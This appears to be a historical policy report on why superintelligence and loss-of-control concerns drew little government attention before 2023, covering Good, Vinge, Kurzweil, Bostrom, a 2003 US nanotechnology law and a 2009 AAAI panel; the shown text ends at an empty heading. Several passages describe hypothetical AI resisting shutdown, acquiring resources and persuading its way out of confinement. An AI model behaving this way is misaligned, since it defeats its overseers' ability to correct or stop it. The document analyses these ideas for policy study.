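# Why superintelligence and the singularity got little attention from policymakers before 2023

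## What the scenarios say and how policy attention is judged

A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. The singularity is the supposed point at which machine-driven change becomes too fast for people to foresee or follow. Mathematicians and novelists have written about both since the mid-twentieth century, and philosophers joined them later. Many of these writers warned of a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

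Governments rarely acted on the warning before 2023. They wrote plenty of AI policy, but most of it dealt with present harms, meaning harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unsafe products. Many documents call these near-term harms. Worries about superintelligence and loss of control were called long-term concerns, regardless of when people thought these might happen.

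Writers also use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) loosely, which causes confusion. AGI is AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines it in much the same way and contrasts it with "narrow" AI, which is good only at particular tasks. In a 2016 report, the White House preferred the name "General AI". An AGI only has to match people, while a superintelligence would far surpass them, so an official could sensibly expect the first without the second. Yet the magazine Quillette (2024) gives AGI, "strong AI" and "the singularity" as other names for superintelligence.

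### Good's explosion and Vinge's singularity

The fear of losing control to machines is about as old as the electronic computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". The statistician I. J. Good proposed a way this could happen.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only a little more than that. People could educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then advance explosively. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978,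 and thought it desirable to have eventually only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. A proposal for international control therefore accompanied the idea almost from the start.

The better-known version came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, reprints the central passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", in which ability rises very fast and human intelligence falls far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people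 need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good found it curious that people seldom made the point outside science fiction.

Good raised the control problem in that proviso but did not dwell on it. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. The paper described the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The word came from a remark by John von Neumann about accelerating technology, though Vinge thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence the essential feature of the singularity. He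 wrote that such intelligence might arise in a computer, in a large network, through close links between people and computers, or through biology, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's paper warned of a danger but gave government officials very little they could do about it. Vinge argued that progress would continue even if every government in the world were "in deadly fear" of the threat, because a country that banned the work would only let someone else get there first. He also argued that locking the machine up would not help. He asked readers to imagine a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, so that a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of theirs. Over some years of its own time, the prisoner would surely find "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Vinge doubted that built-in rules would work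 either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a weaker machine, and competition would favour the more dangerous models. He thought people had some freedom to set the initial conditions, but admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

### Kurzweil's promise and Bostrom's problem

Twelve years later, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the singularity sound like something to look forward to. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book, available online from the Kurzweil Library, he calls the coming epoch "neither utopian nor dystopian", but he mostly describes benefits, such as people living as long as they want and minds outgrowing the limits of the brain.

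Kurzweil's argument in *The Singularity Is Near* rests on extrapolation. In a set of questions and answers about the book, he said that the power of information technology doubles about every year, which multiplies it a thousandfold in a decade. He expected the computing needed to match the human brain, about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, to cost around $1,000 by 2020. The software would come from reverse-engineering the brain. According to the publisher's notes to the sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, the 2005 book predicted human-level machine intelligence for 2029. The singularity would follow in 2045, and the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

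Control hardly comes up in this version, because people and machines merge, leaving no separate machine to lose control of. Kurzweil worried about other dangers, above all engineered viruses. He wanted more spending on defences but opposed any attempt to give the technologies up. When the imaginary questioner asks what would protect people from a "pathological AI", Kurzweil answers that a more intelligent AI would. The questioner compares this to the story of the universe resting on an endless stack of turtles. Kurzweil replies that the more advanced civilization usually prevails, and refers the reader to chapter 8.

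The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) about the question left unanswered in that exchange. The book rests on two theses, which *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's 2015 review in the journal *Futures*, explains clearly. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, since intelligence is only the ability to achieve goals. It is logically possible for a being as clever as Einstein to want above all to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals call for many of the same means. Whatever an agent wants, it will usually do better if it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged, improves its thinking and acquires resources.

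Bostrom (2014), in the interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, used the example of a superintelligent agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. It has no malice toward people, but it would have reasons to harm them, because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and their bodies contain atoms it could use. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, compared humanity's bargaining position with that of chimpanzees facing humans. A superintelligence would foresee an attempt to switch it off and take precautions, so Bostrom concluded that its makers must get its goals right before it becomes powerful, and added that nobody yet knew how. These scenarios describe an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

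Bostrom also gave Good's explosion a formula. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it further:

dI/dt = D / R

Here I is intelligence, D is effort ("optimization power") and R is difficulty ("recalcitrance"). Once a machine does its own research, D rises with I. If D is proportional to I and R stays constant, growth is exponential. If R also rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and growth is linear. Good's argument establishes that a machine could take over the design work, but much of the disagreement about an explosion is over how R behaves, which the argument does not settle.

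Brundage collected several doubts about a fast rise to superintelligence. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many separate mental skills, so no single change would improve them all and there is no obvious way for one project to get far ahead of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who worked through Bostrom's book, found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology speeds its progress. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that exponentially growing complexity might stall research, but stressed that anyone's view was an informed guess. None of these doubts refutes the control argument, because a machine that became superintelligent slowly could still have the wrong goal, although people would have more time to notice.

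### Two claims and two moods

The warnings therefore contain two claims. The first, about timing, is that superintelligence is possible, perhaps soon. The second, about control, is that people will find it hard to correct or stop once it exists. The claims usually appear together, but a policymaker can accept one and reject the other. Bostrom was unsure about timing. When asked how long people had, he answered "Nobody knows" and cited a survey of AI experts whose median view gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by mid-century. Kurzweil was sure of his dates but not very worried about control.

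An official who rejects the timing claim can leave the subject for later. Many newspaper critics of Bostrom did much the same in 2015 when they pointed to the limits of AI at the time. Brundage thought they had missed the point that the control problem may be hard enough to justify research decades ahead. When that research has to start depends on how long it will take as well as on when superintelligence will arrive. Someone who expects superintelligence in fifty years can wait forty if they think making it safe will take ten years of work, but has to start now if they think it will take fifty.

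Rejecting the claim that superintelligence would be hard to control makes the date of its arrival almost irrelevant. If engineers who can build an advanced system can also control it, then it is one more hazardous product, and ordinary testing and liability rules may be enough. This is a reasonable starting position for a regulator. Bostrom tries to show in his theses why it would fail for a machine that can plan around its operators.

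Hopeful and fearful accounts of the singularity share Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and much of their vocabulary, and even sympathetic readers confuse the two. The introduction to a 2014 interview with Bostrom, Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, describes the businessman Elon Musk as joining Kurzweil in "vocalizing concern", which is an odd description of Kurzweil, whose book promises an escape from ageing. Bostrom's own past made the two accounts harder to separate. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* traces his ideas to his earlier years as a transhumanist, in a movement that the magazine calls "quasi-utopian".

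Bostrom tried to keep superintelligence separate from the singularity. In the book's first chapter, *Past developments and present capabilities*, he says the book is not about exponential growth or the ideas people group under the term "singularity". The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence still traced the book's back story to the singularity in *Review of Superintelligence* (2016), and called that idea "a new religion for the areligious".

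Officials also often dismissed both versions at once, which matters because the two need different answers. Evidence that computing trends are flattening is a good reply to Kurzweil's dates, but it doesn't show that people could stop a badly designed superintelligence if one arrived in 2145 instead of 2045.

### A scale for policy attention

"Little attention" is vague, so policy attention here means what an official body does about a subject. The scale below has five levels, from lowest to highest. It was created for this report to compare the cases, and no government uses it.

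1. Mention: an official document or speech names the subject and moves on.
2. Assessment: the body weighs evidence or arguments and reaches a view, which may be that the danger is remote.
3. Recommendation: the body advises somebody to do something about it.
4. Money or staff: a government pays for work on it or gives people the job.
5. Binding duty: a law obliges somebody to act on it.

Only action on superintelligence or loss of control counts, and each case is scored by the highest step it reaches. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a wiser decision. A committee that hears the argument, finds it weak and explains why has reached the second step, and it may have been right to stop there. Some steps can also have less effect than they appear to. For example, a law that only requires officials to keep a subject in mind has the form of a binding duty but may change nothing.

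Suppose a parliament holds an inquiry into AI in hospitals. One witness brings up superintelligence, and the committee gives the remark a sentence in its report, which counts as a mention. If the committee also questions three professors about superintelligence and concludes that it is fifty years off, it has made an assessment. If it then asks the science ministry to review the matter every five years, it has made a recommendation. The ministry files the advice and hires nobody, so the case stops at step three. The next year, the same parliament passes a law that fines hospitals for using biased diagnostic software. The law creates a binding duty and may be useful, but it does not raise the score because it deals with a present harm.

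For this subject, "recent" means since spring 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for only a few months and governments were starting to treat extreme risks from advanced AI as their responsibility. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan complains that political energy now "clusters around future, speculative systems" at the expense of workers and others whom existing systems harm. O'Sullivan cites an American executive order, a British taskforce and a part of the European Union's AI Act as evidence. This criticism would have been hard to make in 2016, when governments had taken little action on such systems.

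The ideas were old by 2023, when Good's paper had been in print for 58 years. NASA had Vinge's paper on its technical reports server, Kurzweil had testified before Congress, and Musk and Bill Gates had enthusiastically recommended Bostrom's book. Brundage reported in 2015 that Musk had also given $10 million for research on keeping advanced AI safe, of which $1.5 million was to go toward a centre that Bostrom led. Officials had heard of all this, and some had looked into it. But for most of those years their response stayed near the bottom of the scale. They mentioned or assessed the ideas, and occasionally made non-binding recommendations.

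## The 2003 United States nanotechnology law that mentioned AI beyond human capacity

In December 2003, nineteen years before ChatGPT's release, President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which gave a permanent legal basis to a federal programme for engineering matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. One clause requires the people running the programme to include AI "which exceeds human capacity" among the concerns they consider. The clause originated with Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, who had raised the subject at a hearing that spring.

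Nanotechnology research already had substantial federal funding. President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in his budget request for 2001, and Congress appropriated about $20.9 billion for the research between then and 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015). There was also a frightening story about nanotechnology, and AI entered the discussion as part of that story.

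### Bill Joy's essay

The House Committee on Science met on 9 April 2003 to discuss what nanotechnology might do to society. The printed record, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), opens with a briefing for members, whose account of the public debate begins with Bill Joy. Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, had argued in an April 2000 Wired essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". The briefing summarized this as a fear of intelligent, self-replicating robots too small to see. It added that many experts considered the idea science fiction, and that Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, about a swarm of such robots, had brought it to a wider public.

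At the hearing, the chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, brought up the "most extravagant" fear, that tiny robots would turn the world into "gray goo", and said he did not share it. The senior Democrat, Ralph Hall, also thought some of the concerns were closer to science fiction. In his prepared statement, Nick Smith, who chaired the research subcommittee, accused campaigners of blurring real risks with imaginary ones to frighten people.

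These members worried more about how the public would react. Several mentioned genetically modified food, which European consumers had rejected, and Hall added nuclear power. They wanted research on the ethics of nanotechnology partly because it was prudent and partly because it might keep voters from turning against the field. For these reasons, which had little to do with machine intelligence, the committee was unusually willing to write societal concerns into a science bill.

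### Sherman's five minutes

The committee had called four witnesses. Ray Kurzweil appeared two years before he published his book on the singularity. Vicki Colvin, a chemist, ran a centre at Rice University that studied how nanomaterials behave in the body and the environment. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, had written about technology out of control. Christine Peterson was president of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promoted molecular manufacturing, a still hypothetical way to build large objects with every atom in a chosen place.

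Boehlert asked each of them for the most serious legitimate concern about nanotechnology, and none mentioned machines more intelligent than people. Kurzweil named self-replication, but added that engineered viruses were the nearer danger. Colvin named the unknown health effects of particles already on sale. Winner feared irreversible harm, and Peterson wanted physicists to settle whether molecular manufacturing was feasible.

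When his turn came, Sherman called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe", ahead of nuclear fusion, because intelligence had produced the fusion bomb. He said less than a decade had passed between Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear explosions and the need to control the spread of nuclear weapons. He imagined a Neanderthal meeting the first Cro-Magnon and wondering "Is that us?", and thought people might soon ask the same about an intelligence that was their offspring, their competitor or a bit of both.

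His five minutes had run out by then, so he asked the witnesses to call out how many years it would take any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence surpassing that of any known human. He advised them to choose a number large enough that no one would hold them to it, because the committee would forget the answer within a decade.

Kurzweil said 26 years, or 2029, the year he later gave in his book. Colvin said 45, or 2048. Peterson said 25 to 30 and expressed surprise that the question had come up in Congress. Winner hoped it would never happen. A staff summary in the National Science Foundation's files, *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), gives the range as 25 to 45 years and describes the question as one about artificial intelligence. Sherman had also included genetic engineering, so a bred or altered human genius would have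 counted.

These guesses, made in a few seconds, are weak evidence of when it would happen, but they show that the committee was not told it was impossible. Even Colvin, the most cautious of the three who gave a number, put it within the lifetime of most people in the room. Boehlert then reminded the audience that Sherman had offered to buy the witnesses lunch, and the next member to speak turned to genetically modified crops.

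A short argument followed about whether anyone should want such an intelligence. Winner said researchers were "plowing onward to create a successor species to the human being" and asked why taxpayers should pay for it. Kurzweil answered that people would merge with their technology, as patients with neural implants had begun to do, so the result would be an enhanced human species rather than a successor. Members and witnesses talked a good deal about stopping tiny machines from copying themselves out of control. They did not discuss how anyone would correct or stop a machine cleverer than its makers, although Vinge had written about that problem ten years earlier.

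Another member, Chris Bell, later asked Colvin whether nanotechnology researchers were trying to create a successor species. She replied that she could not predict the future. Like Kurzweil, she expected any such intelligence to become part of people, but she thought it was too distant, with too many possible futures in between, for anyone to study accurately. She said health effects could be studied now, and getting them wrong might ruin the whole field.

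Kurzweil gave the opposing view a few minutes later. He said a generation of technology used to last as long as a human generation, but now took two to four years and would soon take one or two. Five or six generations could therefore pass in about a decade, and scientists who looked only one or two generations ahead would be unprepared. This gave the committee a reason to look further ahead, but no experiment to fund. Colvin's position was much easier to act on, because her centre could test a particle for toxicity the following week.

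### From "nonhuman intelligence" to the statute

The bill that Boehlert and Michael Honda introduced in February required research on "societal and ethical concerns" and did not mention AI. The House Committee on Science met to amend it on 1 May, and its report, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), lists what Sherman proposed.

One amendment added environmental concerns and the possible development of "non-human intelligence" to the subjects the research should cover. Another asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the safe development of nanotechnology, and the amended bill lists AI among the study's topics. The committee adopted both by voice vote. Sherman also proposed, with Bell, setting aside at least five percent of the programme's money for research on its social and ethical effects, but the committee voted this down. Colvin had recommended that figure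 at the hearing, and Kurzweil had suggested three to five percent, following the example of the Human Genome Project.

The trade publication Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) said politicians had "festooned" the bill with new initiatives, and gave the study of nonhuman intelligence as its example. It also reported a spirited argument over the five percent set-aside. The committee rejected the set-aside on the same day it accepted Sherman's wording. The bill authorised $2.36 billion over three years, so the set-aside would have come to roughly $118 million. Most of that would surely have gone to toxicology and public consultation, but researchers studying machine intelligence could have applied for some of it.

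In a passage explaining its own views, the House Committee on Science wrote that the research should address technologies that might create "entities with intelligence surpassing that of the average human today". This is a lower bar than superintelligence, but the committee plainly stated that the subject deserved study.

Sherman explained his reasoning in a House floor speech on 7 May, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). He distinguished "wet" nanotechnology, meaning genetic engineering, from "dry" nanotechnology, meaning computer engineering. He said either might create an intelligence that became humanity's protector or competitor, or kept people as pets. He conceded that none of this would arrive within the decade, but argued that working out how to deal with it would take longer than that. In 2015, Brundage made the same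 case for an early start. Sherman was also filling time. He began by promising to extend his remarks until the chairman's next speakers arrived, and ended by saying that his "effort to stall" had worked.

The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19. After two months of negotiation with the Senate, it approved the final text on 20 November. The wording on AI had changed again by then.

| Version (2003) | What the programme had to address |
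|---|---|
| Bill as introduced, February | "societal and ethical concerns", with no mention of AI |
| Bill as amended in committee, May | "the possible development of nonhuman intelligence" |
| Final Act, November | the use of nanotechnology in developing AI "which exceeds human capacity" |

The final version is the most specific about ability because it refers to AI that exceeds human capacity. A machine as intelligent as a dog would be a nonhuman intelligence but would not meet that standard. The final version also covers only AI that nanotechnology helps to develop, so an advance in software alone would arguably fall outside it. Congress did not define AI or human capacity, so a loose reading could include a pocket calculator.

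In the debate on the final text, printed in the Congressional Record as *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), Boehlert and Hall both praised the provisions on societal concerns, but neither mentioned AI. Hall also thanked Sherman for the annual reports that would let Congress track those concerns.

### What the clause required, and of whom

The clause is paragraph (b)(10) of section 7501 in title 15 of the United States Code. The Code's *Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2018) lists it among the activities that the national programme "shall include". The President must carry out the programme through federal agencies and a coordination office. The National Science and Technology Council, part of the executive branch, oversees the programme. The clause requires nothing of companies or universities unless they take part in the programme.

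Congress listed four ways to meet the duty:

- a research programme to identify ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns
- activities on such concerns at the new nanotechnology research centres
- research on the concerns alongside the technical work, "insofar as possible"
- public discussions, such as citizens' panels

The paragraph mentions AI in its opening words but not in any of its four items. An agency could reasonably claim to have done everything on the list without addressing AI, for example by funding a study of nanoparticles in river water and holding a public meeting about nanoparticles in sunscreen.

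The law's oversight requirements were also loose. The annual report to Congress had to give each agency's total spending on paragraph (b)(10), without a breakdown showing whether any of it went to AI. An advisory panel had to judge whether the programme was adequately addressing societal, ethical, legal, environmental and workforce concerns, but this requirement did not mention AI. Congress authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies and earmarked none of it for the question of AI beyond human capacity. It also ordered a new centre to study the societal implications of nanotechnology, but did not list machine intelligence among the centre's subjects.

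Congress also told the coordination office to arrange for the National Research Council, the research arm of the national academies, to review the programme every three years. As part of the first review, the council had to do a "one-time study" of whether the responsible development of nanotechnology needed standards, guidelines or strategies. The study had to include six topics, the sixth of which was the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence. The phrase about exceeding human capacity does not appear in that item, so the council could cover the topic without considering machines more capable than people.

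### What became of it

The National Research Council accepted the assignment as Congress had written it, and its *Statement of Task* for the review reproduces the six topics, including AI. The council assigned the review to a committee under its National Materials Advisory Board, which suited nanotechnology but was an odd place for a question about superhuman minds.

Congress had wanted the results by June 2005, but the National Research Council published the review in 2006, as *A Matter of Size*. The publisher's description lists four subjects: the economic impact of nanotechnology, a comparison of American research with that of foreign competitors, the state of responsible development, and the feasibility of molecular self-assembly. AI came under responsible development, along with self-replicating machines, encryption and the other topics Congress had listed.

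Congress amended the Act in January 2017, changing the outside reviews from every three years to every four, but left the clause on AI unchanged. The clause was still in force in December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT, according to U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, an updated text of the law. The next year, the President's council of science advisers (PCAST, 2023) recommended that Congress end the Act or substantially revise it, citing the success of the nanotechnology initiative and the maturity of the field.

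In March 2007, the singularity appeared in another congressional document on nanotechnology, a Joint Economic Committee study called *Nanotechnology: The Future Is Coming Sooner Than You Think*. The study described the singularity as a stage that some observers expected after 2020, when intelligent machines would speed up scientific discovery, but took no position on whether this would happen.

Sherman took up Winner's phrase from the hearing, "successor species", as a theme in speeches in 2007, 2013 and 2019. He was still offering amendments on the issue in June 2026, twenty-three years after asking his question.

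### Why it came as nanotechnology, and what that cost

The nanotechnology law mentioned AI partly because Joy had grouped robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology into one threat, under a title people remembered. People also used the word "nanotechnology" loosely. Sherman told the House that it included virtually all cutting-edge science, including computer engineering, and by that definition superhuman AI was one of its products. The witnesses encouraged this broad usage. Kurzweil expected molecular circuits to keep computers improving after ordinary chips reached their limits, which made nanotechnology a step toward the human-level AI he predicted for 2029.

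The most important reason may be practical. Boehlert's bill already had a section on ethics and the support of both parties, the White House and companies such as Intel and IBM. Sherman only needed to add a few words to a list. Nobody had to vote for a separate law about AI or give anything up to accept the addition.

Because Congress put the question of AI beyond human capacity in a nanotechnology law, the question went to people chosen for other expertise. The Act's advisers had to know about nanotechnology or its effects on society, and its reviewers worked under a materials board. Both groups had good reason to spend their time on particles that were already in cosmetics. This was a defensible choice given what anyone knew in 2003, and Sherman himself did not claim that the danger was near.

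A bigger budget alone might not have changed much. The briefing for the April hearing describes an earlier attempt, in 2001, when the National Science Foundation invited proposals on the societal implications of nanotechnology. Few researchers applied, and the foundation funded none of them. The National Academy of Sciences blamed the design of the scheme, which made social research one of six optional extras in a competition for physicists and engineers. The foundation's review committees also included no social scientists. Superhuman AI was in an even weaker position under the 2003 Act. It was one example within one paragraph, with no office or budget of its own and nobody whose job depended on it.

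The clause is binding, which puts it at the top of the scale of policy attention, but officials can comply without doing anything in particular. The timetable shows how little Congress expected of it. The witnesses had put superhuman intelligence 25 to 45 years away, and Sherman had argued that preparing for it would be slow. Congress ordered repeated reviews of the nanotechnology programme but only a single study that included AI, to be done within the first two years.

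## The 2009 panel of AI researchers that advised reassurance

Congress had sent its question about superhuman AI to experts on materials and nanotechnology. Five years later, in 2008, AI researchers took up the question themselves. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's oldest major scientific society, commissioned a panel to consider where AI might lead in the long run. The panel doubted that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale, and it advised scientists to tell the public so.

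Horvitz felt some pressure to respond to the singularity. Kurzweil's ideas had caught on in Silicon Valley, where Singularity University began offering courses in the summer of 2009. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said that AI researchers would have to make some statement sooner or later, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. He compared the enthusiasts' ideas to the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will be carried up to heaven. He also had a more ordinary motive, which he recalled in *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024). AI was starting to find real-world uses, and he thought researchers had a responsibility to understand the effects.

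The panel's terms of reference, which AAAI still publishes, cite Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity. The panel had to review and respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences".

### Who sat on it

The panel had 25 members, counting Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. The others included Barbara Grosz of Harvard, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, and Sebastian Thrun, who built driverless cars. Vinge and Kurzweil were not members, so the panel knew their arguments only from their writings.

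The panel divided its work among three subgroups. David McAllester, who headed a computer science institute in Chicago, chaired the subgroup on the pace of progress and control. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California led one on near-term disruptive advances, and David Waltz of Columbia led one on ethics and law. After several months of email and telephone calls, 19 of the members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast.

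Horvitz and Selman presented the main points that July in a one-hour session at IJCAI, a large international AI conference. IJCAI's programme entry, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists six other panel members as speakers, but not McAllester, whose subgroup had dealt with loss of control.

### What the chairs reported

In August, the chairs published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). They described two popular expectations of AI, the utopia of Kurzweil's singularity and the catastrophe of films in which robots escape control. They called both "radical" and wrote that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems".

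McAllester's subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to teach the public about AI's benefits and shift attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

The same subgroup thought more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems would help reduce unexpected outcomes. Verifying a system means establishing the range of its possible behaviour in advance, by mathematical proof if possible. Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different kinds of accelerating intelligence, so that technical work could show how likely and how dangerous each kind was. This advice would have counted as recommendation, the third step on the scale of policy attention, if a government had issued it.

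Most of the report concerned nearer-term problems. Tambe's subgroup wanted AI methods that protect privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning and uncertainties, and smoother handovers between automated systems and people. Waltz's subgroup asked who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake nobody foresaw, and worried about machines that appear to care about people but feel nothing.

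The chairs took a different approach to crime. They warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that studies its victims over a long period and then acts in secret. They knew of no such attack, but they recommended starting on defences before any evidence of one appeared. The panel could easily picture how existing malware would become cleverer, whereas nobody could describe the steps from the AI of 2009 to a superintelligence.

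Tom Mitchell, a panel member from Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that he arrived thinking Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. The meeting changed his thinking, but he came away wanting to speak out about the vast amount of data that companies and others collect about people's private lives.

### The missing reasons

The panel wanted scientists to share the reasons for their comfort, but the interim report gives very few. Horvitz and Selman reported no survey of researchers or count of the panel's views, and gave no probability or time period for the "low likelihood" of radical outcomes. They wrote that members had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but did not say where Good's reasoning failed or answer Vinge's point that a fast enough mind would talk its way out of confinement.

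The closest the chairs came to giving evidence was their remark at the end that AI scientists found their field's progress "somewhat disappointing". The field had good reason to be cautious about predictions. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation that studied the history of AI forecasts, found that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Many had learned from the failure of earlier, overoptimistic forecasts. This experience is relevant to the claim about timing but not to the claim about control. Even on timing, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published by MIRI, a nonprofit that had long warned about superintelligence, argued that past underestimates of the difficulty do not guarantee that AI will never succeed.

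The advice is also in tension with the research proposals. Some members wanted technical work to find out how likely an intelligence explosion was, while their subgroup proposed telling the public that it was unlikely. Scientists can reasonably want to test a view they hold tentatively, but they should then present it to the public as tentative.

McAllester himself was not reassured. According to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Singularity* (2009), McAllester told him in July 2009 that the singularity could come within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually, though he would not commit to a date. McAllester expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and that a computer would later improve itself repeatedly in an "AI chain reaction". Fortnow disagreed because he believed that people think in ways computers never can.

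Readers who followed the debate about superintelligence could not find the panel's rationale. One emailed McAllester to ask whether anyone had made progress in sharing it. McAllester replied that many people had supported the report's wording, but that he personally thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of a chain reaction in the next few decades, and that he was trying his hardest to cause one. Horvitz told an interviewer that expecting an automated receptionist to take over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747, but admitted to "mixed feelings" about the singularity.

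The phrase "overall skeptical" therefore obscured a real disagreement involving the chair of the subgroup responsible for the finding. Six years later, Grosz (2015) summarised the panel's findings in slides titled *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. She acknowledged differences of opinion among AI researchers about loss of control, and the possibility that technical surprises such as deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, would cause a jump in ability. The interim report had not mentioned deep learning.

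A final report might have given the reasons. The New York Times had reported that one would be issued later in 2009, but it seems never to have appeared. When a book of essays on the singularity reprinted the interim report as Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2012), the abstract still described the final report as not yet issued. The panel's page at AAAI has only the interim report and the slides from the July session.

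The 2012 book printed two replies. The computer scientist Itamar Arel thought the report reflected researchers' disappointment that no breakthrough had come. He argued that one might well come soon, perhaps with help from neuroscience, which he said had inspired work such as deep learning. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level AI was plausible and ask how long people would have before they could no longer control its development. He warned that dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge, whose reply was much gentler, agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and machines was important, and thought it was the best way to secure a good outcome.

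Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, went further than Arel and used the panel as an example of "AI risk denial", which he defined as rejecting any concern about AI, even about systems already in use. That is unfair, because the panel devoted two of its three subgroups to such concerns. He argued more convincingly that knowing how to build AI does not make a researcher an expert on its safety. He also thought that people whose careers depend on AI have an interest in believing it safe. In 2009, though, very few people studied AI safety, and leading AI researchers were the obvious people to ask.

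### The comparison with recombinant DNA

Horvitz and Selman wrote that they chose Asilomar mainly because it is a fabulous place for a reflective meeting, but they also had its history in mind. In 1975, biologists met there to discuss recombinant DNA, the technique of moving genes from one organism to another. They had already halted some experiments because they feared creating biological hazards, and the meeting led to guidelines that let the research continue.

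The chairs admired the biologists' sense of responsibility and hoped to write a report as crisp and readable as theirs. But they thought the biologists had needed to act urgently because discoveries were coming fast and a moratorium was in place, while AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress". Some panel members thought the sense of urgency about AI came from non-experts, and the chairs mentioned Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film as examples.

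The panel's case for calm therefore rested mostly on slow progress. If a field moves slowly, its researchers can expect to see a danger coming and deal with it then, so they don't need to stop experiments or write rules. This reasoning is sensible for most technologies, but an intelligence explosion would by definition break with the earlier pace, so decades of slow progress are poor evidence against one.

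Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, told The New York Times that scientists should engage the public before the two sides become entrenched, as they had over genetically modified food. Members of Congress had raised the same example as a concern when they discussed nanotechnology in 2003.

In 2009 the contrast with biology had been a reason for calm, but Selman's later slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, presented AI as the harder technology to contain. He noted that recombinant DNA experiments had put researchers and the public at immediate risk, and that biologists could reduce the risk by physically containing the work and banning some of it. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, since face recognition already existed and driverless cars needed autonomy. He preferred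 to build in safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate AI module that monitors it.

### Why opinion moved within five years

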